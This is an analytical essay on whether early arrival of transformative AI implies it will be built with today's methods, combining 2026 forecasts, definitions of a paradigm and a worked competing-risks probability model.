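# Does early arrival of transformative AI imply that it will be built with today's methods?

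## What the claim says and what counts as a break in methods

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It does not exist yet, so researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, have to choose their projects without knowing when it will arrive or what methods its developers will use. Many of them infer the methods from the timing. They reason that if transformative AI arrives within a few years, it will run on methods close to today's, because a new approach would not have time to mature, but that if it takes decades, the methods could be very different.

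Suppose a company finishes such a system in 2029. A method that nobody had thought of in 2026 would have had to go from first idea to the most capable system in the world in three years. Now suppose the date is 2050. Researchers would have had twenty-four years to find a new approach, drop it, find a better one and build up to full scale. The 2050 system might still descend directly from today's, but one should be less sure of it. With M for "developers used current methods" and T for the year of arrival, the claim is that

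P(M | T = 2029) > P(M | T = 2050).

This is the link between dates and methods, or "the link" for short. It is conditional, so it does not imply anything about whether 2029 is a likely date. Someone who thinks current methods will never produce transformative AI can accept the link and conclude that transformative AI will not arrive in 2029. The inequality also does not specify how high the two probabilities are or how far apart they are, and much of the disagreement is about those two questions.

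The current methods, or "current paradigm", roughly start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, using an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to reduce errors. The result is a large language model, or LLM. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which they set the model tasks and reinforce whatever behaviour led to success. To get a better system, they add computation and make many smaller refinements. This description does not settle whether a given future system would count as built with current methods.

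### How far apart the forecasts are

A person's timeline is a probability distribution over the year transformative AI arrives. Most forecasters ask instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, or about an earlier milestone. Each group of forecasters writes its own definition of what it is forecasting.

Some of the shortest timelines of 2026 come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by a lot. This means AI so good at AI research that a company would rather use the AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to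 automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

These forecasts moved a long way within one year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for a lesser milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Then METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published the results of about eleven weeks spent with internal data from the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times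 the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

Lifland and colleagues name that report as the biggest single reason for their new dates. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Either the news was very big or the model was poor, and they look for what was wrong with the model. Outsiders cannot fully check the report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic redacted parts of it, and that one of the company's co-founders conceded this makes METR's work harder to check.

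The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts at the long end. It surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records at predicting world events. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it is before 2039 and a 25% chance that it is after 2065. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is very roughly 40%. The superforecasters' corresponding median year is 2047.

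Differing definitions explain part of any such gap. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. They also find that people still disagree substantially when they share both definitions and information. That seems to be the case here. The November forecasters put the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything arriving before 2028 at up to 65%. This is a higher standard of skill than the panel's 90th percentile, and the requirements on price and availability can hardly account for a difference of twenty years.

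The survey's age explains a little more, since it closed in May, half a year before METR's report. The panel has also underestimated progress. Its median expert guessed that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, succeeding 80% of the time. METR had already put one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. These errors do not refute a median of 2050, but they are a reason to lean towards an earlier date than the panel's.

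### Where to draw the border

The link between early arrival and today's methods means little without a definition of a break in methods. A break is a change of method large enough that knowledge about current systems may no longer hold for the new ones.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines the paradigm very broadly. It includes any technique that builds on three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capability, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. The definition covers language models, the tools and surrounding software that let them act as agents, and AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go through reinforcement learning and search. The paper's examples of what would fall outside are uploaded human minds and systems that make minimal use of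 learning, which in practice means something like the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s.

About a year later, another group at the same laboratory, with three authors in common, drew a tighter boundary around today's methods. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) starts from the current recipe. Developers train a large transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, on human-generated data, fine-tune it in several stages, and then freeze its parameters. The paper distinguishes evolutions of this recipe from shifts. Evolutions include continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after release, and recurrence, in which a network carries information forward from step to step and so escapes the limit on how much text it can take in at once. Shifts are "completely novel architectures or optimization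 procedures", and the paper's speculative examples include networks of spiking artificial neurons and analog computing.

Their test for an evolution is social. A method counts as an evolution of the current paradigm if a very large and active research community already works on it, with models near the largest scale. A method that counts as a shift today would therefore become an evolution once enough people took it up, even if the method itself stayed the same. The test also makes the link between early arrival and today's methods partly true by definition, because the methods many people already work on are the ones that could be ready soon. The border between shifts and evolutions is not sharp either. They list explicit world models (internal representations of how an environment behaves) among the possible shifts, and a few paragraphs later they list internal world models among the directions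 in which the current paradigm is evolving.

The blogger Scott Alexander turns the yes-or-no question into one of degree. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, written in 2026, he lists the discoveries that led to modern language models and treats them as an evolutionary tree:

- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers of units
- 2010: modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers
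- 2017: the transformer and the language model
- 2022: chatbots, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers
- 2024: chain of thought, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers

Today's chatbots share a recent ancestor on this tree. Alexander asks which ancestor AGI and language models will share. He thinks it very likely that AGI will use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and probable that it will use deep learning. Two well-known sceptics about language models fit on the tree as well. On his reading, Yann LeCun expects the first AGI to come from deep learning but not from LLMs, while Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. (Alexander also argues that a further discovery of this size could come within a few years, which is a separate dispute.)

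The dates roughly illustrate the link between early arrival and today's methods. Of the six entries, one falls in the three years before 2026 and four fall in the twenty-four years before 2026. If discoveries continued at that rate, a system built in 2029 would be about one branching away from today's, and a system built in 2050 about four. This count is crude because Alexander chose the entries with hindsight and the recent ones are much smaller steps than the early ones.

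### One system under three definitions

A network built some years from now might differ from today's leading models in two ways. First, it would not be a transformer. A transformer compares each piece of a text with the others, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. This network would instead keep a running summary of the text, so its computation would grow only in proportion to length. Mamba and S4 already work this way. Second, its parameters would keep changing after release as it learned from its work.

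Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a network that keeps learning on the job plainly belongs to the current paradigm, since the network learns and its developers scale it up. Their safety plan covers less, because it sets aside "goal drift", the possibility that a system which learns or reasons powerfully while in use could change so much that safety training before release no longer holds. They judge that present systems fall well short of this and that reaching that point may take significant innovation in architecture. They also expect that many of their techniques could be extended to such systems. Still, a network that keeps learning on the job is the sort of system that raises this worry, so their plan would only partly cover it.

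Genewein and colleagues list continual learning as an evolution and discuss Mamba and S4 under the same heading, so they would class the network as an evolution, not a shift. That classification would change if a design nobody has yet tried replaced Mamba and everything else stayed the same, because the system would then have a completely novel architecture, which counts as a shift.

On Alexander's tree, the network branches off from language models before 2017, and its nearest shared ancestor with them is deep learning. This is about where LeCun expects AGI to be. The tree doesn't include whether parameters freeze, although this may be the more important of the two differences for safety.

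Researchers need to know whether their results would carry over, and that depends on the research. Shah and colleagues want ways to judge whether an AI's action is good or bad even when the AI is more capable than its overseers. Developers would need such judgements for any system they train by learning and search, including this one. Results from a safety test run before release would carry over less well, because they describe parameters that the network no longer has. Research on the inner mechanisms of transformers might not carry over either.

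### What a wide or narrow definition does to the link

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Under the widest definition of current methods, the probability that developers use them might be 0.99 for a system built in 2029 and 0.95 for one built in 2050. An early system would then almost certainly use current methods, but the date hardly matters, and knowing only that the system will learn at scale gives a safety researcher little to work with. If replacing the transformer counts as a break, the probabilities might instead be 0.85 and 0.3. The date then matters a great deal, and the conclusion is more useful because people know many specific things about transformers. However, a planner who counts on transformers in 2029 would be wrong about one time in seven.

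Narrowing the definition helps only up to a point. Genewein and colleagues observe that, over about a year, the later stages of training had started to match and overtake general pretraining in computation used. They also report relatively broad agreement that the present recipe, unaltered, will not reach human-level AGI. If "current methods" meant that exact recipe, a system built in 2029 probably would not use it, and neither would one built in 2050, so the arrival date would again make little difference. The link between early arrival and current methods is most useful when the definition is neither very broad nor very narrow.

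Someone might defend the link using the wide definition, under which it is almost beyond dispute, and then conclude, without noticing the mistake, that findings about today's language models will apply to transformative AI. That conclusion requires the link to hold under a narrow definition, which the defence did not show.

### Evidence about methods, or a condition for planning

People use the link between early arrival and today's methods for two purposes, which place different demands on it. One is to treat a belief about dates as evidence about methods. Readers persuaded by the November forecast should think it more likely that transformative AI will come from something like a language model, and readers who trust the median of 2050 should think it less likely. Any weakness in the forecast also weakens the conclusion about methods.

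A planner can use the link between early arrival and today's methods without believing any forecast. She supposes that transformative AI arrives by 2030, infers that it would use something like today's methods, and asks what research would help in that case. The supposition only has to be plausible and important enough to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts in general this way. They compare them to contingencies in defence planning, where planners prepare responses without first agreeing on how likely each contingency is.

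Shah and colleagues do some of both. They think the current paradigm is the most plausible route to powerful AI, chiefly because of its record and the lack of a strong competitor. But they claim only that powerful AI by 2030 is plausible, and from this they derive an "anytime" approach, a set of safety measures that developers could put in place quickly whenever the need arose. Such measures have to fit the way developers train models now. Shah and colleagues also focus on the current paradigm partly "as a matter of pragmatism", arguing that nobody can plan against the risks of AI without some idea of how developers will build it. They concentrate on evidence up to 2030 and accept that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm took over.

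This kind of planning can make sense even if early arrival is unlikely, as long as the stakes are high enough. It would stop making sense if we learned that AI could arrive early and by new methods, because assuming early arrival would then no longer tell the planner what to study. Planning this way also gives her no reason to say that AGI will be a language model. A team with good reasons to plan for 2030 will hire people who know language models and publish papers about them, and after a few years its members may start to talk as if their assumption were a forecast.

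## Why early arrival would favour current methods: a worked probability model

In a given year, developers could build transformative AI with the methods they already have, or someone could build it first with a newer method. Inferring the method from the arrival date means comparing these two possibilities. A small probability model puts numbers on the comparison and brings out some assumptions that are easy to miss in a verbal argument.

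### Two routes and the quantities in them

On the current route, developers keep improving today's methods. The route's hazard rate is the chance that they produce transformative AI in a given year, if nobody has done so before then.

On the new route, someone must first discover a new method, and discovery also has a hazard rate. Developers then need time, called the lead time, to turn the first working idea into a frontier system. The model assumes that every new method has the same lead time and produces transformative AI as soon as the lead time ends. Whichever route succeeds first determines both when transformative AI arrives and which method built it.

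Statisticians call this a competing-risks model and use it mostly in medicine. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients*, a study of fragility fractures, describes the standard form. Researchers follow people from a common starting point until the first of several possible events occurs, after which they can't observe the others. Forecasters have also applied hazard rates to AI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) treated the development of AGI as a series of trials, each with some chance of success. That model has only one route to AGI and makes almost no assumptions about how AI works.

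Write c(t) for the hazard rate of the current route t years from now, and n(t) for the rate at which the new route delivers a finished system. In a short interval around year t, the chance of success by each route is proportional to its rate. So if transformative AI arrives at time t, the probability that developers used current methods is

P(M | T = t) = c(t) / (c(t) + n(t)).

The chance that transformative AI has not arrived before year t cancels out, because it multiplies both routes equally. The odds that current methods produced transformative AI therefore depend only on the ratio of the two rates at the time of arrival. The arrival date is evidence about methods only if this ratio changes over time, and early arrival favours current methods only if their rate falls over time relative to the other route's.

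### A worked case

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the current route has a hazard rate of 8% a year for five years and 3% a year after that. Suppose discovery has a rate of 8% a year throughout, and the lead time is six years. (I.e. these are continuous rates, so 8% a year means slightly less than an 8% chance over a whole year.)

Only the discovery rate is close to a published guess. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine more years, with a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, his estimate is sixteen years, with a 25% chance within five. Those 25% chances correspond to average rates of roughly 10% and 6% a year. A constant rate of 8% lies between them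 and gives a median wait of just under nine years.

In the first five years of the worked case, a new method cannot produce transformative AI, because even one discovered tomorrow would still be in development. The chance that transformative AI arrives in this period is 33%, and if it does, the probability that it was built with current methods is 100%.

Now suppose year five has passed without transformative AI. Over the next year the new route still cannot deliver it, and current methods have about a 3% chance. From year six onwards the new route delivers at 8% a year, because its rate equals the discovery rate six years earlier. Current methods continue at 3% a year, so they account for 3/11, or 27%, of arrivals from then on. As of year five, the chance of arrival by year 20 is 79%, of which current methods contribute 24 percentage points. If transformative AI arrives between years 5 and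 20, there is therefore about a 30% chance that current methods produced it.

In the notation of the original claim, with 2026 as year zero, P(M | T = 2029) is 100% and P(M | T = 2050) is 27%. Other assumptions give other gaps:

| Lead time | Do current methods slow after year 5? | Chance of arrival within 5 years | Current methods' share of arrivals within 5 years | Current methods' share of arrivals in years 5 to 20 |
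|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | Yes | 33% | 100% | 30% |
| 1 year | Yes | 51% | 57% | 27% |
| None | Yes | 55% | 50% | 27% |
| 6 years | No | 33% | 100% | 54% |
| None | No | 55% | 50% | 50% |

Without a lead time or a slowdown, each route has a constant 8% chance of succeeding each year. Whenever transformative AI arrives, the two routes are equally likely to have produced it, so the date is no evidence of which method was used. More discoveries can happen in twenty-four years than in three, but that isn't enough to make early arrival favour current methods, because if transformative AI took twenty-four years, current methods also went that long without succeeding.

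The figure of 100% would be the same however poor the prospects of current methods were, so it is not strong support for them. If we cut their rate to 0.5% a year, the chance of arrival within five years falls to about 2%, but developers would still have used current methods in all of those cases. Sceptics about language models can therefore accept the figure too.

### Where the link comes from

Early arrival would favour current methods for two independent reasons. New methods take time to develop, so they are less likely to produce transformative AI early. Current methods have their highest chance of success in the next few years, so they are less likely to be responsible if it arrives late. Either reason alone is enough to make the use of current methods more likely given early arrival than given late arrival.

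A lead time raises the early figure because the new route cannot produce transformative AI until the lead time has passed. The size of the increase depends heavily on whether the lead time is longer than the period that counts as early. If that period is five years, the early figure is 100% with a lead time of six years, about 75% with three years, and 57% with one year.

People disagree about which of these is realistic. Alexander thinks the lead time would now be short, because bringing past methods to maturity mostly meant scaling them up, and leading companies already have the computing capacity to do that quickly for any new method they are willing to bet on. Shah and colleagues give reasons to expect more delay. AI developers have built their infrastructure for the current paradigm, so a new one could probably not use it as efficiently, and the current paradigm has a head start in research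 expertise. Both sets of claims could be true, since a company could have plenty of chips that suit a new method rather badly. The history of earlier methods gives some evidence on how long the lead time tends to be.

The model also assumes that nothing is in development today, so a new method has to begin from zero. Suppose instead that researchers have been making discoveries at 8% a year for the past six years, and that an outsider cannot tell which obscure papers contain them. Some method might then already be five years into its six-year development. Given what the outsider knows, the new route delivers at 8% a year from the first day, as if there were no lead time, and the early figure drops from 100% to 50%. A long lead time therefore supports the link between early arrival and current methods only for someone who can say with some confidence that no rival method is well on its way.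 People who follow AI research closely can partly do this, because a method about to overtake language models next year should already have impressive results. They are less able to rule out a method that is four years away.

The other source of the link, a chance of success that is highest in the next few years, makes current methods less likely if arrival is late. In the table, a slowdown without any lead time gives current methods a 50% probability if arrival is early and 27% if it is late. Early arrival is then still linked to current methods, but they are no more likely than new ones. A later slowdown therefore gives almost no help to a planner who assumes arrival within five years and wants to know what to study. For current methods to be the likelier route in that period, they need a lead time or a much higher rate of success than new ones. If their rate were 16% a year against 8%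 for new methods, they would account for two thirds of early arrivals even with no lead time.

Current methods could really slow down, for example if developers can no longer add computation as fast as they have been doing. Davidson's framework has a way to represent this. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, a trial in the framework need not be a calendar year. In one version it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop an AI system. When computation grows quickly, a single year contains many trials, and when growth slows the yearly chance of success falls with it. The choice matters in practice. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years and 15% with computation. (Both figures date from 2021 and leave out nearly all evidence about how close AI systems have come, so they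 are no use as forecasts now.)

The hazard rate can also fall while the pace of research stays the same, because each year without success is evidence that current methods can't produce transformative AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they can, with a hazard rate of 16% a year, and a 50% chance that they never can. The overall rate today is then 8%. It falls to about 5% after five years without success and to 2.7% after ten. If a new route had a constant rate of 8%, transformative AI that arrived today would have a 50% chance of coming from current methods, compared with about 25% if it arrived ten years from now.

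How fast the rate should fall depends on how sure we were of it at the start. In an example from Epoch AI, the initial chance of AGI is 1 in 100 per trial. After a hundred failures, someone who held that estimate weakly should lower it to 1 in 200, while someone who held it ten times as firmly should lower it only to 1 in 110. Similarly, someone who is very unsure whether language models are enough has good reason to accept the link between early arrival and current methods, since they will learn a lot about this in the coming years. Someone who is certain that language models will eventually be enough, and expects no slowdown, has only the lead time as a reason to accept it.

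### Counting the same evidence twice

Everything so far takes the date of arrival as given, but in practice nobody knows the date, and people reason from their timelines instead. Suppose someone sees current systems improving fast and concludes both that transformative AI will probably use current methods and that it will arrive soon. Although early arrival favours current methods, this person's short timelines should add little or nothing to their confidence in those methods, because both conclusions rest on the same evidence.

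Short timelines are usually short because of the success of current methods. In a 2025 online exchange about whether AGI would need a new paradigm, one commenter objected that the success of language models is the only reason people have very short timelines. Without it, the commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years. Another participant replied that computation has also become cheap enough for researchers to run many experiments at roughly the scale of what a human brain computes in a lifetime, which could produce a new method whether or not language models succeed. It seems to me that the reply is right that language models aren't the only reason. But the same participant thought this consideration fairly weak by itself, and nobody forecasts AGI by 2027 because of cheap computation alone.

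Tsvi's dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* shows the same dependence in more detail. His opponent, Abram, gives about a 50% chance that AI which improves itself rapidly and without limit will exist by 2029. Abram first argues from past progress: GPT-1 wrote at roughly elementary-school level in 2018, and Claude 3 Opus at roughly graduate-school level in 2024. He gives up the simple form of this argument when Tsvi points out that the models learn mostly from human data and so might stall at a human level. He then relies on two changes in training at OpenAI, human feedback in 2022 and practice at reasoning on tasks with checkable answers in 2024. Tsvi denies that any of this justifies the extrapolation. If Tsvi is right, Abram loses both his short timeline and much of his reason to expect continuity with today's methods.

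Abram also admits that his median date for superintelligence is decades away after talking to Tsvi and less than ten years away after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo. Someone who has heard both sets of arguments therefore learns very little more from Abram's current estimate.

Philosophers call this relation screening off. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) gives the example of a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The prints are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. Once the detective knows that the suspect was there at the time of the crime, the prints add no further evidence of guilt. Weatherson also describes why it seems like "double counting" to support a conclusion with both a piece of evidence and one's own judgment based on it. LessWrong's entry *screening off* applies the idea to experts, whose belief in a claim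 is not additional evidence for someone who already knows the arguments that persuaded them. Their belief is still additional evidence if it tracks the truth in some other way, for example because they have seen unpublished results.

The same goes for the November forecasts, which moved mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. A reader who has already taken that report into account should not treat the new dates as separate evidence that current methods will succeed.

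In the worked case, the original numbers give a 53% probability that current methods win at any date. Suppose we double the current route's rate for the next five years, from 8% to 16%, because of good results from language models. The chance of arrival within five years rises from 33% to 55%, and the probability that current methods win rises to 68%. Both increases follow from the same change in the rate, so the 68% already includes the effect of shorter timelines. Someone who then updated again on the shorter timelines, with the same force, would count the same evidence twice and end up at 81%.

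Timelines could also shorten for a reason that counts against current methods. If we instead double the discovery rate in the case with a one-year lead time, the chance of arrival within five years rises from 51% to 65%, but current methods' share of those early arrivals falls from 57% to 41%. One of Abram's reasons is a little like this. The release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, persuaded him that attachment to their methods won't stop the leading companies from innovating when returns diminish. That is a reason to expect AGI sooner, but also to expect the companies to change methods on the way.

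A planner who merely supposes that transformative AI arrives by 2030 avoids the double counting, because she isn't treating anyone's forecast as evidence. An actual arrival in 2029 would also give us new evidence about methods, whereas a forecast of 2029 is mostly a summary of what we already know.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats the two routes as independent, but in reality they compete for money and people. The same problem arises in medical statistics, where *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* warns that it is often unreasonable to assume that competing causes of death are independent. Shah and colleagues argue that as long as the current paradigm delivers progress, developers have less incentive to invest in unproven alternatives, which are riskier and could leave their existing infrastructure stranded.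 But they also note that developers may want alternatives that deliver the same improvements at lower cost. Alexander expects the leading companies to avoid new paradigms while scaling works. If it stopped working, he thinks they would spend a few months trying proposals they already have.

This kind of dependence strengthens the link between early arrival and current methods. Suppose the discovery rate is 4% a year while current methods are doing well and 12% once they slow down. Even with no lead time, current methods would then account for 67% of arrivals in the first five years and 20% afterwards, compared with 50% and 27% when the discovery rate is constant. But if proposals for new methods already exist, the lead time after a stall could be very short, so an early stall could lead to an early switch. Other influences, such as cheaper computation, may speed up both routes. If they speed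 up both by the same proportion, the ratio of the rates stays the same and only the arrival date changes.

The fixed lead time also makes current methods' share of early arrivals too high, because lead times would vary and the shortest ones matter most for early arrival. Suppose half of new methods need two years and half need ten, which keeps the average at six. Current methods' share of arrivals within five years then falls from 100% to about 80%. An average lead time longer than five years is therefore weak support for a share near 100%, which would require showing that short lead times are rare.

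The 8% discovery rate may also be too high. In the model, a new method always produces transformative AI when its lead time ends. Alexander's estimate is for a paradigm as revolutionary as the transformer or deep learning, and neither of those has produced transformative AI so far. If only half of such discoveries could produce it, the rate should be 4%. In the original case, current methods' share of arrivals in years 5 to 20 would then rise from 30% to about 46%, and the link between early arrival and current methods would be weaker.

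The model also needs a sharp line between current and new methods. The two changes in training that Abram describes came less than two years apart, and most people would now place both inside the current paradigm. Someone who had defined current methods narrowly in 2021 might have counted each change as a new method, and would have needed a discovery rate closer to 50% a year than 8%. A future system could also combine a language model with a newly discovered way of learning. It would fit neither route, and might have an unusually short lead time because developers would already have built half of it.

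Finally, the model assumes that AI systems do no research. If they come to do a large part of it, they could raise the discovery rate and shorten the lead time just as current methods approach success. That is when the link between early arrival and current methods depends most on new methods being slow. Cutting the lead time from six years to one, with the discovery rate unchanged, lowers the early figure from 100% to 57%.

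## The view that early arrival means today's methods

The argument that transformative AI would be built with existing methods if it arrived early is older than today's language models. In November 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), asked what would follow if developers built AGI without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AGI. Its developers would run known techniques with far more computation and adjust them until they worked.

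Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%. His main evidence was that, over thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well against approaches that required researchers to understand thinking first. He also guessed that someone in 1990 who had to describe one concrete way AGI might work could easily have given roughly the same possibility a 10 to 20% chance. He wrote that alignment research matters more if powerful AI comes relatively soon, and that in those cases "the probability of prosaic AGI seems to be much higher". He gave no argument for this link between early arrival and prosaic AGI, presumably because it seemed obvious.

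Most of Christiano's case was about what to work on, and it would hold even if prosaic AGI were fairly unlikely. Some people thought alignment researchers should wait until they knew what powerful AI looked like. Christiano replied that if prosaic AGI is plausible, they may already know. He also thought that missing details, such as the exact architecture, mattered little at that stage. Even if every possible design needs its own solution, knowing the right design in advance speeds up the work by at most one divided by the probability of the most likely design. If that probability is 50%, researchers who bet on the most likely design will be right half the time, so knowing the right one in advance could at most double their progress. If it is 10%, knowing could increase their progress up to tenfold. Whatever AGI people eventually built would also probably share techniques, and therefore problems,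 with prosaic AGI.

These are good reasons to study current methods, but they don't make AGI any more likely to use them. The same is true of the reasons for a project that began at about the same time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where some researchers thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from 2016, discusses how to make AGI act as intended if it resembles present-day machine learning. Its premise is only that future AGI may plausibly share many qualities with current systems, which is enough to justify a research agenda.

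Ten years later, Christiano's broad category looks well chosen, since today's leading models are prosaic by most readings of his definition. His more specific guess has proved less accurate. He expected any superhuman system to rely mainly on reinforcement learning, and pictured agents that learn to play games or to maximise a company's profit. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, but only after training a model to predict human text. Someone who had prepared in 2016 for agents trained from scratch would have missed this training on text, which is the most important part of the method.

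### The nearcasting scenario

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like the present. In one version, developers build it soon and with methods like those AI companies already focus on. Karnofsky noted that this assumption is especially likely to hold if transformative AI arrives especially soon. Like Christiano, he stated the link without defending it at length.

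He then described a scenario, borrowing a fictional company called Magma and most of its training methods from an analysis by Ajeya Cotra, another researcher who studies AI risk. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can develop transformative AI within about a year. They train their models with what Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks, which roughly means that people give a thumbs up or thumbs down to what the model does on a broad range of tasks, and training reinforces what they approve of. Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for safety without expecting a competitor to release a less safe one in the meantime.

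Little else has changed. Researchers may have found something better than the transformer, but models still gain their abilities by trial and error, and nobody understands much of what goes on inside them. AI has many new commercial uses, but it hasn't yet automated science, and the economy isn't growing by more than 30% a year (very roughly ten times the current global rate). Karnofsky's idea of "methods like today's" is fairly broad, since it would still apply if the transformer were replaced.

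Some details of Karnofsky's nearcast are already out of date. Since 2024, developers have also relied on reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Hardly anyone would call this a new paradigm, but it matters for safety because a model that learns to pass an automatic test may go wrong in different ways from one that learns to please people. Karnofsky wrote that any nearcast would probably look silly in some respects with hindsight, and he hoped that people would learn from repeating the exercise as the world changed.

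A bigger problem is how abrupt the scenario is. If the world has barely changed a year before transformative AI arrives, the transition has to be extremely fast. Karnofsky concedes this, and says it is a key way reality will probably differ from his scenario. He expects the real transition to be much faster than most people imagine, but not quite that fast.

On a more gradual path to 2029 than the one in Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems would spend a few years becoming useful to AI research before they became transformative. During those years, companies would have more money and better tools for trying new ideas. The scenario skips this period, so methods stay the same in it partly because it assumes that the world does too until the last moment. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2029, but eventful years before then, should be less sure of unchanged methods than the scenario suggests.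 Karnofsky defends the abrupt transition partly on the grounds that it is easier to picture, which is no evidence that it will happen. He also thinks that early arrival would probably involve a faster transition than late arrival. If he is right, the scenario is less misleading, though still too abrupt by his own account.

### DeepMind's six claims

Unlike Christiano and Karnofsky, Shah and colleagues tried to show that a new method couldn't arrive in time. In their April 2025 safety plan for Google DeepMind, they assume that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way to make AI more capable. They name two objections that would falsify this assumption if true: progress might slow drastically and indefinitely before AI can do severe harm, or a new paradigm might replace the current one.

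They make three claims against the idea that AI progress will hit a wall: computation, data and algorithmic efficiency have driven AI's long-run improvement, all three can plausibly keep growing at their historical rates until about 2030, and this growth will keep producing meaningful gains. They think the evidence strongly supports the claim about the past, and they call the support for the claim about future gains reasonable, with some uncertainty.

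The historical evidence for this view is substantial. Computation for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Studies found that language models' prediction errors fall smoothly and predictably as computation, data and model size grow, and one trend held over six orders of magnitude. Algorithms also improved. In 2012 a network called AlexNet set a new standard for recognising images, and by 2019 developers could match its accuracy with one forty-fourth of the computation. For language models, the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

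However, much of this record comes from methods that other methods later replaced. In computer vision, convolutional networks, which have built-in assumptions about the structure of images, led the field for years. As Shah and colleagues point out, transformers overtook them only when developers trained on far more than the million or so images in the standard collection. Growth in data and computation changed which architecture worked best. The record is therefore good evidence that developers will keep using learning at scale, but much weaker evidence that they will keep using any particular design.

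Meaningful gains might also stop short of transformative AI. This hardly matters to a planner who supposes that transformative AI arrives by 2030, because she already assumes that some method succeeds. In the probability model, evidence against a wall raises the success rate of current methods, and evidence against a shift lowers the success rate of new ones. She needs both kinds of evidence. Even if current methods achieved very little by 2030, she would still want to know whether anything else could have succeeded in so short a time.

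Shah and colleagues make three arguments against a shift away from today's methods. The first is that the current paradigm has a large head start in money and expertise. The cost of training frontier systems grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. Nvidia, the largest supplier of chips for training them, grew about thirtyfold in five years. AI courses on Coursera, an online education company, had 6.8 million enrollments in 2023. Companies have to plan investments on this scale in advance, and changing them is expensive.

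Proponents of this view also argue that there is little incentive to invest in other methods while current ones keep improving, and that research on alternatives takes longer to produce results. They know of no alternative, mature or nascent, that comes close to competing with current methods.

All of this is convincing against the alternatives they mention, emulations of human minds and systems that hardly learn, but less so against a new kind of neural network. Such a network might run less efficiently on today's chips, but it would probably still run on them, and most of the people who took those courses could work on it. The figures for Nvidia and Coursera measure commitment to AI, or at most to deep learning, and are weak evidence of commitment to language models in particular.

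In a 2025 online discussion, one participant pointed out that several newer architectures, including Mamba, match the transformer without substantially beating it. The participant took this to mean that most gains come from scale, so changing the architecture would make little difference. Another replied that these designs might all share a limitation of the overall approach, in which case a very different method could still do much better.

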